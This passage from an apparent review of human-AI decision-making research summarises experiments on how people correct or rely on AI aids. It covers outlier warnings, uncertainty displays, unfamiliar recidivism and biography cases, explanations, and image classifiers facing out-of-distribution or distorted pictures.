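| Average if half the days are festival days | 35 | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| Average if one day in ten is a festival day | 15 | 25 | 5 | 0 |

She corrects the forecasts too little on festival days and too much on ordinary days, when she does worse than the uncorrected aid. If half the days are festival days, her corrections still reduce the average error. If only one in ten is, she would do better to leave the forecasts alone, and better still to add 10 every day and accept a large error at each festival. As with overriding, correcting without distinguishing outliers from ordinary cases does the most harm where outliers are rare.

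The first experiment in *Warnings and Endorsements* compared people who faced a mixture of inliers and outliers with people who faced only one kind. Those who faced the mixture were 143% to 176% further from the optimal prediction, or about 2.4 to 2.8 times as far.

People who saw only outliers came much closer to the optimum, so the outliers were not too hard in themselves. Participants could find a suitable correction for either kind of case, but they had trouble when they had to tell the two kinds apart and change the correction from one case to the next.

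But people can fail to vary their corrections for several reasons. The baker may not notice that tomorrow is unusual. She may notice, but not realize that the aid does worse on unusual days. Or she may know both, but not know whether to add 40 or 80. Only the first two are failures to recognize the limits of the aid's competence, and we can't tell from the size of her correction which of the three happened.

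### Warnings on outliers and endorsements of ordinary cases

The second experiment in *Warnings and Endorsements* tested a warning that appeared when a case's features made it an outlier and an endorsement that appeared when they made it an inlier. Both left the prediction visible for the person to correct, unlike an aid that abstains and gives no answer. The warning reduced people's distance from the optimal prediction by 35% on average and the endorsement by 28%. Together they reduced it by 49%.

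An endorsement can improve accuracy when people interfere with good predictions, as Poursabzi-Sangdeh's participants did on ordinary apartments. The baker also corrects too much on ordinary days, and a message that the case is normal gives her a reason to add less.

More surprisingly, the two messages together did better than the warning alone. An endorsement adds no information if every outlier carries a warning, because a case without a warning must then be ordinary. People apparently did not draw this conclusion, or did not act on it. A designer who adds warnings for outliers but no message for ordinary cases may therefore lose part of the benefit.

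Combining the two experiments suggests that even people who received both messages were further from the optimum than those who saw only one kind of case. In the first experiment, seeing a mixture of cases multiplied people's distance from the optimum by 2.43 to 2.76. In the second, the two messages together reduced that distance by 49%, which would still leave people 24% to 41% further away than those who saw only one kind. This assumes that people without messages were as far off in the second experiment as in the first. Part of the remaining gap may come from the baker's third difficulty, since a message that a case is unusual doesn't tell her how much to add.

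Designers must also decide how unusual a case has to be to trigger a warning. On a day slightly busier than any in the training data, the aid might predict 15 loaves too few. If the baker sees a warning and adds 60, as she would for a festival, she overshoots by 45. Without the warning, she would have added 35 and overshot by 20. An on/off warning can therefore cause a new kind of naive adjusting, in which people treat mild outliers like extreme ones.

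In a third experiment, DiSorbo and colleagues tested cases whose features were just outside the range of the training data, which they call "fringeliers". The warnings and endorsements still worked for these cases. This is encouraging because, in practice, many cases are likely to fall near the edge of an aid's training data.

### Deciding which cases deserve a warning

The simplest way to find outliers is to check whether any feature is outside its range in the aid's training data. A developer can do this for a table of bedrooms and square feet, but not for the pixels of an image, which require more complicated methods. Even for apartments, checking each feature separately can miss the important cases. Three bathrooms and 726 square feet are each ordinary for an apartment on the Upper West Side, but the combination is strange.

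Statisticians have measures for this. One is the Mahalanobis distance, the subject of a paper that *Warnings and Endorsements* cites, which takes account of how features vary together. Take two features and express each as a number of standard deviations above or below its average, x and y. If their correlation is r, the squared distance of a case from the average case is

D² = (x² + y² − 2rxy) / (1 − r²)

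Suppose the number of bathrooms and the floor area have a correlation of 0.8. An apartment that is 1.5 standard deviations above average on both has a squared Mahalanobis distance (D²) of 2.5. An apartment with the same number of bathrooms but a floor area 1.5 standard deviations below average has a D² of 22.5. Each feature is equally far from its average in both apartments, but D is three times as large for the second.

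Such a measure will also flag some unusual apartments that the model prices correctly. If the warning leads a user to change those predictions, her estimates become less accurate. The reductions of 35% and 49% come from cases where outliers did need larger corrections, and they would be smaller in a market where the model prices many outliers correctly.

### Showing the spread of a prediction

Instead of giving a warning, a designer could show how uncertain the prediction is and let the user decide how much to rely on it. McGrath, Mehta and colleagues tried this with 190 people in *When Does Uncertainty Matter?* (2020). Half were recruited online, and most of the other half were students or researchers. Participants estimated the monthly rent of apartments in Cambridge, Massachusetts, saw a model's prediction, and revised their estimates.

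One group saw only the predicted rent. The other four also saw a curve showing the model's estimated probability of different rents. The curve was a narrow bell (standard deviation $80) for one group, a wide bell (standard deviation $250) for another, lopsided for a third, and two-peaked for the fourth, with hardly any probability at the predicted rent between the peaks. The researchers drew these curves by hand to get the shapes they wanted.

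People who saw any curve ended up an average of $49 closer to the model's prediction than people who saw none (p = 0.004). This held even for the wide and two-peaked curves, which might be expected to make people more cautious. The narrow bell brought people closest, but there was only weak evidence that it mattered which display people saw (p = 0.069).

It would be easy to read this as a failure to understand uncertainty, but following a prediction with a wide spread can be sensible. Suppose a participant's own guesses are typically off by $500, and her errors are independent of the model's. The best weight to put on the model's prediction is then

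w = 500² / (500² + s²)

where s is the standard deviation of the model's errors. With the narrow bell, w is 0.98. With the wide one it is 0.80, so she should still move four-fifths of the way to the model. The group without a curve had only three practice apartments to judge by, on which the model had been off by $84, $40 and $510. After an error of $510, a standard deviation of $250 might be reassuring.

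The two peaks are also a weaker reason for caution than they seem. The researchers told participants that their scores would depend on their average distance from the true rent. If the rent is equally likely to be $3,250 or $3,750, every guess from $3,250 to $3,750 has an expected distance of $250, so someone who moves to the predicted $3,500 doesn't worsen their expected score.

The experiment also could not show whether people can distinguish good predictions from bad ones. Each participant saw a curve of the same width for every apartment, as if the model were equally confident in all its predictions. The apartments were hypothetical and had no true rents, so McGrath and colleagues measured agreement with the model rather than accuracy. A fair comparison with warnings would show people narrow curves for ordinary apartments and wide ones for outliers, then check whether they corrected the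 predictions for outliers more.

Familiarity with machine learning may affect how people read such displays. Among the 52 participants with a strong background in it, those who saw the narrow bell changed their estimates most, while the other curves had about the same effect as no curve. People with less background showed no clear pattern. Only nine of the 52 saw the narrow bell, so this result is tentative and needs follow-up. Participants who knew about local rents from having lived in the area started closer to the model's predictions and changed their estimates less than other participants, and both groups ended up about equally far from the model.

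McGrath and colleagues also mention an experiment by Leffrang and Müller in which displays of uncertainty had the opposite effect. People were less willing to follow forecasts of the number of hospital beds that COVID-19 patients would occupy when the display made the uncertainty more conspicuous. The tasks and the displays both differed, so it isn't clear which reversed the result.

A real model would also have to supply the spread, and a standard linear regression would supply a misleading one for the three-bathroom apartment. Its formula does widen the spread for unusual cases. The standard deviation of a new prediction is proportional to

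√(1 + 1/n + D²/(n − 1))

where n is the number of training examples and D the Mahalanobis distance. With 75 examples, the number of listings behind the Cambridge model, the spread for the apartment with D² = 22.5 is only about 12% wider than for the one with D² = 2.5. A user would see a standard deviation of $280 instead of $250, and the curve would still centre on the inflated price. The calculation assumes that the straight line continues to hold outside the data, which is the very assumption that fails for a third bathroom in 726 square feet. A message that points to the bathrooms gives the user a reason to question it.

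## Team accuracy on unfamiliar cases in recidivism and profession prediction

Some cases unlike an AI aid's training data look odd to anyone, such as a 726-square-foot apartment with three bathrooms, but many look ordinary. If developers train a model only on defendants aged 25 and over, a 22-year-old is out of distribution, yet a judge would see nothing strange in his file.

Liu and colleagues built an experiment around unfamiliar cases, which ordinary test sets leave out. They expected people to contribute more on these cases, because a model's patterns may fail on them while a person can still see that a prediction makes no sense. They therefore predicted that people with an aid would come closer to the accuracy of the aid alone on unfamiliar cases than on familiar ones. They also predicted that people would agree with the aid less often on unfamiliar cases, including when it was wrong.

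These predictions need separate evidence, since people can come closer to an aid's accuracy just because it has got worse, even if they haven't noticed.

### Young defendants and short biographies

The experiment had three tasks. In the pretrial task, participants predicted whether a defendant released before trial would miss court or be arrested again. In the reoffending task, they predicted whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. In both tasks, they saw seven facts about the defendant, including age, race and criminal record. In the profession task, participants read a short online biography and decided whether the person was a psychologist, physician, surgeon, teacher or professor.

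Liu and colleagues trained a simple linear model for each task on only part of the data. They trained the pretrial model on defendants aged 25 or over, the reoffending model on those aged 26 or over, and the profession model on biographies of at least 281 characters. They then tested each model on held-out cases of the same kind and on the younger defendants or shorter biographies. Half the defendants in the test sets had the bad outcome, so guessing would score 50%.

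The researchers also tried splitting the pretrial data by gender, but the model's accuracy differed by only about one percentage point between the gender it was trained on and the other. Defendants of the other gender were out of distribution but still within the model's competence, so the split was not useful for the experiment.

For each task, Liu and colleagues recruited 1,296 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. Each person judged ten familiar and ten unfamiliar cases. A sixth never had an aid. A third saw the model's predictions, with explanations, only on a few practice cases, and the remaining half saw them on the test cases too. The table shows the accuracy of the people without an aid and of the model on the same cases.

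| Task | Test cases | Person alone | Aid alone | Difference in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pretrial | Familiar (25 and over) | 60.9% | 68.4% | −7.5 |
| Pretrial | Unfamiliar (under 25) | 55.9% | 55.0% | +0.9 |
| Reoffending | Familiar (26 and over) | 60.0% | 65.5% | −5.5 |
| Reoffending | Unfamiliar (under 26) | 54.5% | 56.1% | −1.6 |
| Profession | Familiar (281 characters or more) | 63.5% | 84.1% | −20.6 |
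| Profession | Unfamiliar (under 281 characters) | 68.4% | 76.6% | −8.2 |

On familiar cases, every group of participants was less accurate than the aid in all three tasks. On unfamiliar cases, participants were still clearly less accurate than the aid at predicting professions but roughly matched it at predicting recidivism. A few groups were slightly more accurate than the aid at recidivism, but never significantly, so Liu and colleagues did not find complementary performance. As they had predicted, nearly every group fell short of the aid by less on unfamiliar cases than on familiar ones.

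### Why the shortfall shrank

The shortfall also shrank for people who had no aid. In the pretrial task, the model's accuracy was 13.4 points lower for younger defendants than for older ones, while unaided people's accuracy was 5 points lower. Unaided people therefore went from 7.5 points behind the model on older defendants to 0.9 points ahead on younger ones. They never saw the model's predictions, so recognizing that it was outside its competence can't explain the change.

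The same thing can happen to people who do see the predictions. On a yes-or-no question, someone who rejects a wrong prediction gets the right answer, and someone who rejects a right one gets it wrong. Her accuracy therefore differs from the aid's by

(1 − a) × w − a × c

where a is the aid's accuracy, w the share of its wrong predictions that she rejects, and c the share of its right predictions that she rejects. Suppose she rejects one prediction in five at random, so that w and c are both 0.2. With the pretrial model's accuracies, she will be 7.4 points behind it on older defendants and only 2 points behind on younger ones. Her behaviour is the same in both cases. To match the aid, she would have to reject wrong predictions about 2.2 times as often as right ones for older defendants, but only 1.2 times as often for younger ones.

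The way Liu and colleagues chose their cases probably exaggerates the change. They picked the age and length limits that produced the largest drop in the model's accuracy. They also drew the final test cases five times and kept the draw with the largest drop. This makes sense for testing whether people notice a drop. But it favours familiar cases on which the model happened to do well, making the model harder for people to match, and unfamiliar cases on which it happened to do badly.

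Even perfect recognition of unfamiliar cases would have improved accuracy at most very little in these tasks. Given the accuracies in the table, a participant in the pretrial task who followed the aid for every older defendant and used her own judgement for every younger one would be expected to get 62.2% of cases right, against 61.7% if she always followed the aid. In the other two tasks, the aid was still more accurate than people on unfamiliar cases, so a participant who recognized those cases and used her own judgement would have done worse than one who always followed the aid.

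### Agreement with predictions that people never saw

How often people agreed with the aid is better evidence of recognition here than accuracy, which is a weak indicator. In the two tasks about defendants, the agreement rate was roughly ten percentage points lower on unfamiliar cases than on familiar ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that people seemed to recognize that the aid was more likely to be wrong about younger defendants.

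But participants who never saw the aid's predictions on the test cases also agreed with them less often for younger defendants. In the pretrial task, the drop was significant in all six groups, including the three without predictions. In the reoffending task, it was significant in all three groups without predictions, but in only one of the three groups with them. Because participants can't doubt predictions they haven't seen, the drop must come at least partly from people and the model judging young defendants differently. For example, a participant might expect a 20-year-old to be reckless whatever his record, while a model trained on no 20-year-olds has to rely on the other facts.

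The same problem affects the finding that people were better at avoiding the aid's errors on unfamiliar cases. In the pretrial task, people agreed with wrong predictions less often for younger defendants than for older ones (p < 0.001), but this was true of every group, including people who had no aid.

A fairer test would compare how far seeing the predictions moves people towards them on familiar and unfamiliar cases. If people recognize that the aid is weak on young defendants, its predictions should move them less there. The results bear on this only indirectly, and they are not encouraging. For younger defendants in the pretrial task, people who saw the predictions agreed with the wrong ones significantly more often than people who had no aid. In the reoffending task, the drop in agreement was less consistent among people who saw the predictions, whereas recognition should have made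 it more consistent. This second result is weak evidence, though, because a drop can be statistically significant in one group and not in another even when the groups don't really differ.

In the profession task, people agreed with the aid slightly more often on the short, unfamiliar biographies, by less than four points and usually by less than two. Liu and colleagues think people may feel unsure when there is little text and turn to the aid, but feel confident enough to overrule it on long biographies, even when it is right. This may be part of the explanation, but people without an aid also gave the model's correct answers more often on short biographies, and they were more accurate on them (68.4% against 63.5%). Some short biographies may be easier, perhaps because they contain little besides the person's profession. Agreeing more with the aid on these cases was also reasonable, because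 the aid was still 8.2 points more accurate than people alone.

These contrasts make it risky to carry a result from one task to another. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) reports a similar difficulty with forecasts. The researchers calculated how much weight to give human and AI forecasts on some topics, then applied those weights to a topic they had left out. The loss of accuracy varied by topic, and for one group of questions about prices, the weights from other topics even gave smaller errors than weights calculated on those questions. If the best way to combine recorded human and AI forecasts changes with the topic, a person who has learned how far to trust an aid on one kind of case can't assume that the same trust suits another.

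### Relying on the aid when the task feels hard

Lai and colleagues mention an experiment from Chiang and Yin's *You'd Better Stop!* (2021), in which people relied more on the aid for unfamiliar cases, although it was less accurate there. Liu and colleagues add that the participants knew about the covariate shift, which makes the result more surprising, because one might expect people who know that the cases have changed to become more careful with the aid.

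According to *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer* (Zhang, Buchner and colleagues, 2024), Chiang and Yin's explanation was that people thought they did worse on the unfamiliar cases. Suppose a woman believes that an aid is right 75% of the time. On familiar cases she is 85% sure of her own answers, so she keeps them. On unfamiliar cases she is only 60% sure, so she follows the aid. If the aid is right on only half of the unfamiliar cases, she follows it where she shouldn't. She has noticed that these cases are harder for her but hasn't considered that they might be harder for the aid too.

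Relying more on an aid that has become less accurate can be the right choice. If a person's own accuracy on unfamiliar cases fell to 45%, an aid that is right half the time would be the better guide. To choose well, the person needs to estimate how much both their own accuracy and the aid's have fallen.

People can agree with an aid less on unfamiliar cases and still rely on it more, so Chiang and Yin's finding is compatible with the lower agreement on young defendants. Suppose that before seeing an aid's predictions, people would match 80% of them on familiar cases and 65% on unfamiliar ones, and that afterward they match 85% and 78%. Agreement is still lower on the unfamiliar cases, but seeing the predictions raised it by 13 points there and by only 5 on the familiar ones. An experimenter who measured only final agreement would conclude that people had become more cautious on unfamiliar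 cases.

### Judging the aid by agreement

A person who gets no feedback might still notice that an aid has become worse if it starts to contradict her on questions she feels sure about. Lu and Yin showed that people do use this kind of agreement to decide how much to rely on an aid. How well it works on unfamiliar cases depends on how good the person's own answers are. On yes-or-no questions, if the person's errors are independent of the aid's, the share of cases on which they agree is

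½ + 2(a − ½)(h − ½)

where a is the aid's accuracy and h the person's. When h is close to ½, agreement stays close to ½ however good or bad the aid is.

Participants in the pretrial task were right about 56% of the time on young defendants. If the aid's accuracy fell from 68.4% to 55%, someone with that accuracy would see only one extra disagreement with the aid in about 63 cases. Someone who was right 90% of the time would see one in about nine. It therefore makes sense for people to pay most attention to cases they feel sure about, provided that they tend to be more accurate when they are more confident.

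People's confidence in their predictions doesn't always match their accuracy. Before their main experiments, Lu and Yin asked 315 people to make predictions about speed dates and say how confident they were. The tasks on which people felt most confident included some that most of them got wrong.

Lu and Yin's third experiment varied how sure people felt when they agreed with the aid and when they disagreed. Disagreements on tasks people felt sure about reduced their reliance on the aid if they had mostly agreed with it on other such tasks, but made no difference if they had mostly agreed with it on tasks they found uncertain.

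If people judge an aid by whether it agrees with them, that could explain part of the difference between the tasks that Liu and colleagues used. The aid contradicted people more often about young defendants, but not about short biographies, so people might have trusted it less on young defendants. To learn this from experience, though, a participant would have had to track agreement separately for older and younger defendants, with only ten cases of each. Judging by agreement could also help explain the greater reliance that Chiang and Yin found. When every case feels hard, people have few confident answers for the aid to contradict, so they get no warning from disagreement. These explanations are inferences, because Lu and Yin did not test people on kinds of case that were new to the aid. Zhang and colleagues describe an experiment by Papenmeier and colleagues that fits the same idea. People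 in it thought an AI was less accurate when it made mistakes on easy tasks than when it made them on difficult ones.

### Explanations and the ability to check an answer

An explanation could give people a reason to reject a model's answer even if they aren't sure of their own. The basic explanations in Liu and colleagues' study used colour to mark the facts or words that counted for and against the model's prediction. An interactive version let participants change a defendant's details with sliders and menus, or delete words from a biography, and see whether the prediction changed.

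In a pilot study, 15 people thought aloud while using these explanations. They tended to disagree with the aid when its reasons went against their intuitions. One rejected a prediction because the model treated a drug offence, which the participant considered minor, as a sign that the defendant would violate the terms of release. Another asked why the model linked violent offences with keeping to the terms. The link may be real, since people facing serious charges have more to lose by misbehaving. Participants were checking whether the reasons sounded right, not whether the model had learned from similar defendants. With this check, they would accept a prediction about a young defendant if the explanation looked plausible, and might reject a correct but surprising one about an older defendant.

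In the main experiment, people with interactive explanations were no more accurate than people with basic ones, and were no less likely to agree with wrong predictions. In the pretrial task, the group that had interactive explanations throughout agreed with wrong predictions the most. In both tasks about defendants, people who could use the sliders during the test found the aid more useful than people with basic explanations did.

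The sliders may also have drawn people's attention to the wrong facts. In the pretrial task, people who had used the sliders were more likely to name age and type of offence among the three facts that had influenced them most, and less likely to name prior convictions, which were among the three facts most closely related to the outcome. In the reoffending task, they named race and sex more often. Liu and colleagues worry that interactive explanations may reinforce people's biases, though they present this as a preliminary finding.

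A participant could use a slider to change a defendant's age from 40 to 22 and see what the model would predict. But the screen would look the same whether the model had been trained on thousands of 22-year-olds or none, so the slider couldn't show where the training data ended.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether explanations work better on easier decisions. They used biographies from the same five professions and had 200 participants, 97 of whom saw the words that had most influenced the aid. Each participant classified 19 biographies with the aid's help, 14 that the aid got right and 5 that it got wrong, and never learned which were which. The misclassified biographies came from a set of 14 that the researchers had chosen because most volunteers in an earlier test had disagreed with the aid about them. Participants who accepted the aid's answer on one of these were therefore probably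 relying on it.

The researchers measured difficulty by how far people without the aid agreed with each other:

d = 1 − (s − 0.2) / 0.8

where s is the share who chose the most popular answer. With five professions to choose from, s can't be lower than 0.2, which gives a difficulty of 1. If 84% of people choose the same profession, the difficulty is 0.2, and if 52% do, it is 0.6. The score depends only on agreement, so a biography that nearly everyone gets wrong in the same way counts as easy.

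Explanations reduced overreliance on the AI when biographies were easy, but the benefit disappeared as difficulty increased. Explanations may have increased overreliance on the AI for the hardest biographies. Zhang and colleagues had expected explanations to make no difference on easy decisions, because people could make those themselves.

Highlighting the words behind an aid's prediction might help people catch some of its errors. Suppose a biography describes a woman who teaches chemistry at a secondary school and volunteers at a hospital on weekends, and the aid calls her a physician and highlights "hospital". A reader who had accepted the answer too quickly can see at once that the aid relied on the wrong detail. If the biography instead describes someone who researches anxiety at a university and sees patients, the aid might choose "psychologist" and highlight "anxiety" when the correct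 answer is "professor". The highlighted word gives a reader torn between the two professions no reason to doubt the aid, and may even persuade her that it is right.

Zhang and colleagues analysed only the cases on which the aid was wrong, so these explanations might also have led people to reject correct answers on easy biographies. The model's training data also included cases of the same kind as the 14 biographies, so the experiment shows when people catch individual errors rather than whether they recognize which kinds of cases the aid handles poorly.

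Some explanations help with hard tasks. Zhang and colleagues cite a maze experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues, in which explanations reduced overreliance on the more difficult mazes when they made the aid's answer easy to check. A complicated maze takes effort to solve, but anyone can trace a proposed path and see whether it hits a wall. People can't check an answer this way from a highlighted word in a biography, nor could they from the visible sums in the price model that Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used.

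A user who can't check the aid's answer needs some other reason to be careful. Chiang and Yin (2022), in *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance*, tried giving laypeople general lessons about machine learning. Such lessons might teach her that an aid can get worse when the cases change, but to apply this to a 22-year-old defendant, she would also have to know which defendants the model was trained on. Liu and colleagues suggest that the aid could show her how similar each case is to its training data.

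## Images that look strange to people and images that are strange to a model

To show users how similar a case is to an aid's training data, developers need a way to measure similarity. Checking the range of each feature doesn't work for photographs, because two pictures of the same cat may differ in nearly every pixel. Developers therefore usually calculate an out-of-distribution score from numbers the model already computes.

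### Two ways to score an unfamiliar image

An image classifier reduces the pixels to a shorter list of numbers, called features, and combines these into one score for each label it has learned. It then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 100%. If the only labels are cat and dog, with scores s_cat and s_dog, the conversion is

P(cat) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_cat − s_dog))

The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so two weak scores can produce the same probability as two strong ones. The probabilities for cat and dog also always add up to 100%, even if the animal is neither.

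Suppose such a classifier has two features. One describes the shape of the face and averages +2 for cats and −2 for dogs. The other describes the tail and averages 0 for both, with a standard deviation of 1. The tail doesn't help to tell cats from dogs, so the classifier gives it no weight, and s_cat − s_dog is 1.75 times the face feature. An average cat has a difference of 3.5, so the classifier rates it 97% "cat". A squirrel with a face value of 2 and a tail value of 8 also has a difference of 3.5, so the classifier rates it 97% "cat" too.

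The simplest out-of-distribution score is the highest probability the model assigns to any class, and a low value suggests an unfamiliar input. The squirrel gets exactly the same score as an average cat. A second kind of score measures how far the input's features are from those of the training images. This score would flag the squirrel because its tail value is eight standard deviations from the average cat's. With many related features, developers can use the Mahalanobis distance, as in the apartment example, or the distance to the nearest training images. But a distance can only reflect features that the network has learned. If the network didn't learn to represent tails from training on cats and dogs, this score would also place the squirrel among the cats.

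The highest probability a classifier gives any label is often a useful signal, because it tends to be higher for familiar images. In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) looked for images on which this signal fails for classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted under 1,000 labels. They gathered 2,000 clear photographs of things that have none of those labels, keeping only photographs to which one standard classifier had given a wrong label with high confidence. One shows a Tyrannosaurus, which has no label but resembles a triceratops, which does.

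They then tested whether the highest probability could separate these photographs from ordinary ones, on a measure where perfect separation scores 100% and guessing about 17%. The standard classifier scored 16%, and the best of the newer designs they describe scored 25%. Using the raw scores from before the conversion to probabilities worked slightly worse. Because the researchers had picked photographs that produced misleading confidence, these results show that the highest probability can fail completely on clear pictures, but not how often it does.

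### Four combinations

A picture can look strange to a person, be out of distribution for a model, both, or neither.

| | In distribution for the model | Out of distribution for the model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Looks ordinary to a person | A typical ImageNet photograph, for a classifier trained on ImageNet | A clear photograph of a swimming alligator that the same kind of classifier labels "lynx" |
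| Looks strange to a person | A photograph covered in random noise, for a classifier trained on photographs with that noise | The same noisy photograph, for a classifier trained only on clean ones |

A person who judges the aid's competence by how odd a picture looks will be right when the picture is strange to both the person and the model, or to neither, and wrong when it is strange to only one of them.

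The noisy photographs come from *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018). People saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose among 16 categories, such as dog, chair and bottle. Three well-known classifiers of the time, trained on undistorted photographs, did the same task. People did better than the classifiers on nearly all of the twelve kinds of distortion. Under strong noise, one classifier labelled almost every picture "bottle".

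The researchers then trained new classifiers on distorted pictures. Each beat people by a large margin on the distortion it was trained on, including noise that people struggled with, but this ability hardly carried over to other distortions. In uniform noise, every pixel becomes lighter or darker by a random amount, and in salt-and-pepper noise, random pixels turn black or white. The two look much alike to people, yet a classifier trained on either one was close to chance, about 6%, on the other. Even classifiers trained on eight distortions got only 11% to 14% right on the kind of noise left out, while a classifier trained on that noise got more than 70%. A user who had seen an aid classify one set of grainy pictures well would have no visible reason to doubt it on the next.

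The alligator is from ImageNet-A, a second collection by Hendrycks and colleagues. These photographs show things that do have an ImageNet label. The researchers downloaded pictures from the internet and deleted those that either of two classifiers could identify. For instance, they downloaded 81,413 pictures of dragonflies, had 8,925 left after this filter, and eventually chose 80 of those. They estimate that people label about 90% of the finished collection correctly. A classifier not used in the selection labeled about 2% correctly, though such classifiers usually get at least 90% of ordinary pictures with these labels right.

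Many of the errors seem to come from backgrounds and textures. Classifiers had learned to associate snow with shovels and feeders with hummingbirds, so they answered "shovel" for snow with no shovel and "hummingbird" for a feeder with no hummingbird. Across different frames of the swimming alligator, the answer changed from "cliff" to "lynx" to "fox squirrel".

People can reject the label "lynx" for a picture of an alligator without knowing anything about classifiers. They can't catch errors this way when the picture looks ordinary and the right answer isn't obvious, as can happen with an X-ray from an unfamiliar hospital.

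### Whether people and models fail on the same pictures

A user who struggles with a blurred picture might suspect that the aid will struggle too. This would be a good guess if people and models tended to fail on the same pictures.

*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) compared 90 people with 52 models on 17 sets of altered pictures, including sketches, silhouettes and blurred photographs. The best models matched or exceeded people's accuracy on most of the sets, although people saw each picture for only a fifth of a second. The largest improvement came from training on more pictures, in one case 940 million. Training data that large may include plenty of sketches and blurred photographs, which would make such pictures in distribution for the model even if they look odd to people.

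To compare errors, the researchers used a measure called error consistency:

κ = (o − e) / (1 − e)

where o is the share of pictures on which person and model are both right or both wrong, and e is the share to expect by chance, given how accurate each is. Suppose each is right on 95% of pictures and they never fail on the same one. They still agree on 90%, which sounds impressive, but by chance they would agree on 90.5%, so κ is slightly below zero. It would be 1 if they failed on exactly the same pictures. Geirhos and colleagues found that models, even of quite different designs, tended to make the same errors as each other, while people made different ones. Training on more pictures brought some models' errors closer to people's, but only on some of the sets.

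*Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed these data, scoring how out-of-distribution each distortion was by how far it reduced people's accuracy, in units of how much accuracy varied on undistorted pictures. It compared errors separately for mild and severe distortions, leaving out those that reduced people to guessing. Under mild distortions, people tended to fail on the same pictures. Almost every model's errors matched people's less well than people's errors matched each other's. Under severe blur or noise, the error consistency between people and one older family of models fell almost to zero.

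Models trained on images and text together came closest to people across both levels of distortion. But Xu and colleagues tested older models, and the systems of 2026 may be different.

The user's guess has some value, because the models' accuracy also fell as the distortions became stronger. She can reasonably expect an aid to do worse on badly blurred photographs than on sharp ones, unless it was trained on blurred ones. But if two pictures are equally blurred and only one puzzles her, her confusion is weak evidence of which one the aid will get wrong. People make a similar inference about language models when they judge them by which questions people find hard.

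Current models still lose accuracy on unfamiliar pictures, at least in puzzles. *AdaLoop* (2026) reports tests on 24 kinds of visual puzzle, such as completing jigsaws and counting points. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 92.6% of the in-distribution puzzles right and 80.6% of the out-of-distribution ones. Google's Gemini 4 Argon got 87.6% and 73.0%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 got 71.3% and 48.7%. The models weren't trained on the puzzles for this test, so the two labels presumably describe how the designers divided the puzzles, rather than what the models had seen before. The out-of-distribution puzzles could also be harder in themselves, which would explain some of the drop. Accuracy on these puzzles also isn't evidence of how the models would label a picture of a swimming alligator.

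### Flags on unfamiliar animals

In *Investigating the Effects of Classification Model Error Type on Trust-relevant Criteria*, Harris, Capiola and colleagues (2025) tested how people respond when an aid flags its own likely errors. In each of five rounds, 130 online participants had 18 seconds to check a grid of 15 labelled animal pictures and correct any mistakes. A green border meant the aid was at least 80% confident, and a yellow border meant it was less confident. Participants started with a $5 bonus and lost 25 cents for every picture that ended up with the wrong label.

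Every grid contained five errors, all with yellow borders. For one group, the errors were on cats and dogs, the animals the model had learned to classify. For the other group, they were on animals outside its training, such as squirrels, which participants had to relabel as "other".

| | Errors on cats and dogs | Errors on other animals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How clear the model's workings seemed (1 to 5) | 2.85 | 3.18 |
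| Time to correct an error | 9.6 seconds | 9.1 seconds |
| Errors corrected, out of five | 4.57 | 4.25 |

People who saw the errors on other animals thought it was clearer how the model worked (p = 0.039) and corrected errors faster (p = 0.026), but they corrected fewer of them (p = 0.001). The two groups did not differ significantly in how well they thought the model performed or how willing they were to rely on it.

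The instructions had told everyone that the model could not classify other animals, so the higher rating for clarity doesn't show that people had discovered a limit of the aid. When participants later wrote that it did well on cats and dogs but poorly on other animals, they may have been repeating what they had read. The instructions gave no reason for errors on cats and dogs, so people in that group came up with their own, such as poor lighting, an odd angle or an unusual breed. These guesses could be correct, but the participants could not check them.

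The lower number of corrections is harder to explain. A squirrel labelled "cat" should be an easy error to spot, particularly with a yellow border, yet participants missed 15% of these errors, compared with about 9% of the errors on cats and dogs. Harris and colleagues suggest that people who understood the flags may have become complacent and looked less carefully. They also note that the difference is small and may be due to chance. The corrections differed too, since one group switched between "cat" and "dog" while the second had to choose "other".

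The experiment had no group without flags, so it can't show how many squirrels people would have caught on their own. The flags were also unrealistically accurate, marking every wrong answer and no right ones. Still, many participants checked the green pictures too, and some ignored the borders and checked everything. One complained that this defeated the purpose of the algorithm. The extra checking slowed them down, but with a real aid that labels a squirrel a cat with 97% confidence, it would have been the only way to catch the error.

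Harris and colleagues mention an unpublished experiment in which people worked faster and more accurately with a classifier whose confidence dropped on errors and unfamiliar images than with one whose confidence stayed high on everything.

### Sets of possible labels

An aid can offer several answers and let the user choose, instead of flagging a doubtful answer. A prediction set is a list of labels that gets longer when the model is less certain. Developers build it to include the right label a chosen percentage of the time, often 95%.

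To do this, developers take labelled images that the model did not train on. For each image, they rank the labels from most to least probable and add up the probabilities down to and including the right label. If this total is at most 0.93 for 95% of the images, they use 0.93 as the threshold. For each new image, the aid lists the most probable labels until their probabilities add up to at least 0.93. If a sharp photograph is 95% "cat", the list contains only "cat". If a blurred one is 40% "cat", 25% "lynx", 15% "fox", 8% "dog" and 6% "rabbit", the aid needs all five labels to reach the threshold, with a total of 0.94.

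The 95% guarantee holds on average for new images from the same distribution as those used to set the threshold, but it no longer applies when the images come from a different one. For example, the classifier gives the squirrel 97% for "cat", which passes the threshold immediately, so the user sees one wrong label and no sign of doubt. A longer list wouldn't contain "squirrel" either, because the classifier has no such label.

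Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, tested prediction sets with 600 people. (This is a different group from the Zhang and colleagues who studied short biographies.) Each participant labelled 16 photographs, choosing from 1,000 ImageNet labels that they could search by keyword. A quarter of the participants had no aid. The others saw either the classifier's top label with its probability, its top ten labels with their probabilities, or a prediction set. Four of the photographs were unaltered. The researchers had added heavy blur, snow or frost to the other twelve, choosing the effects that lowered the classifier's accuracy most.

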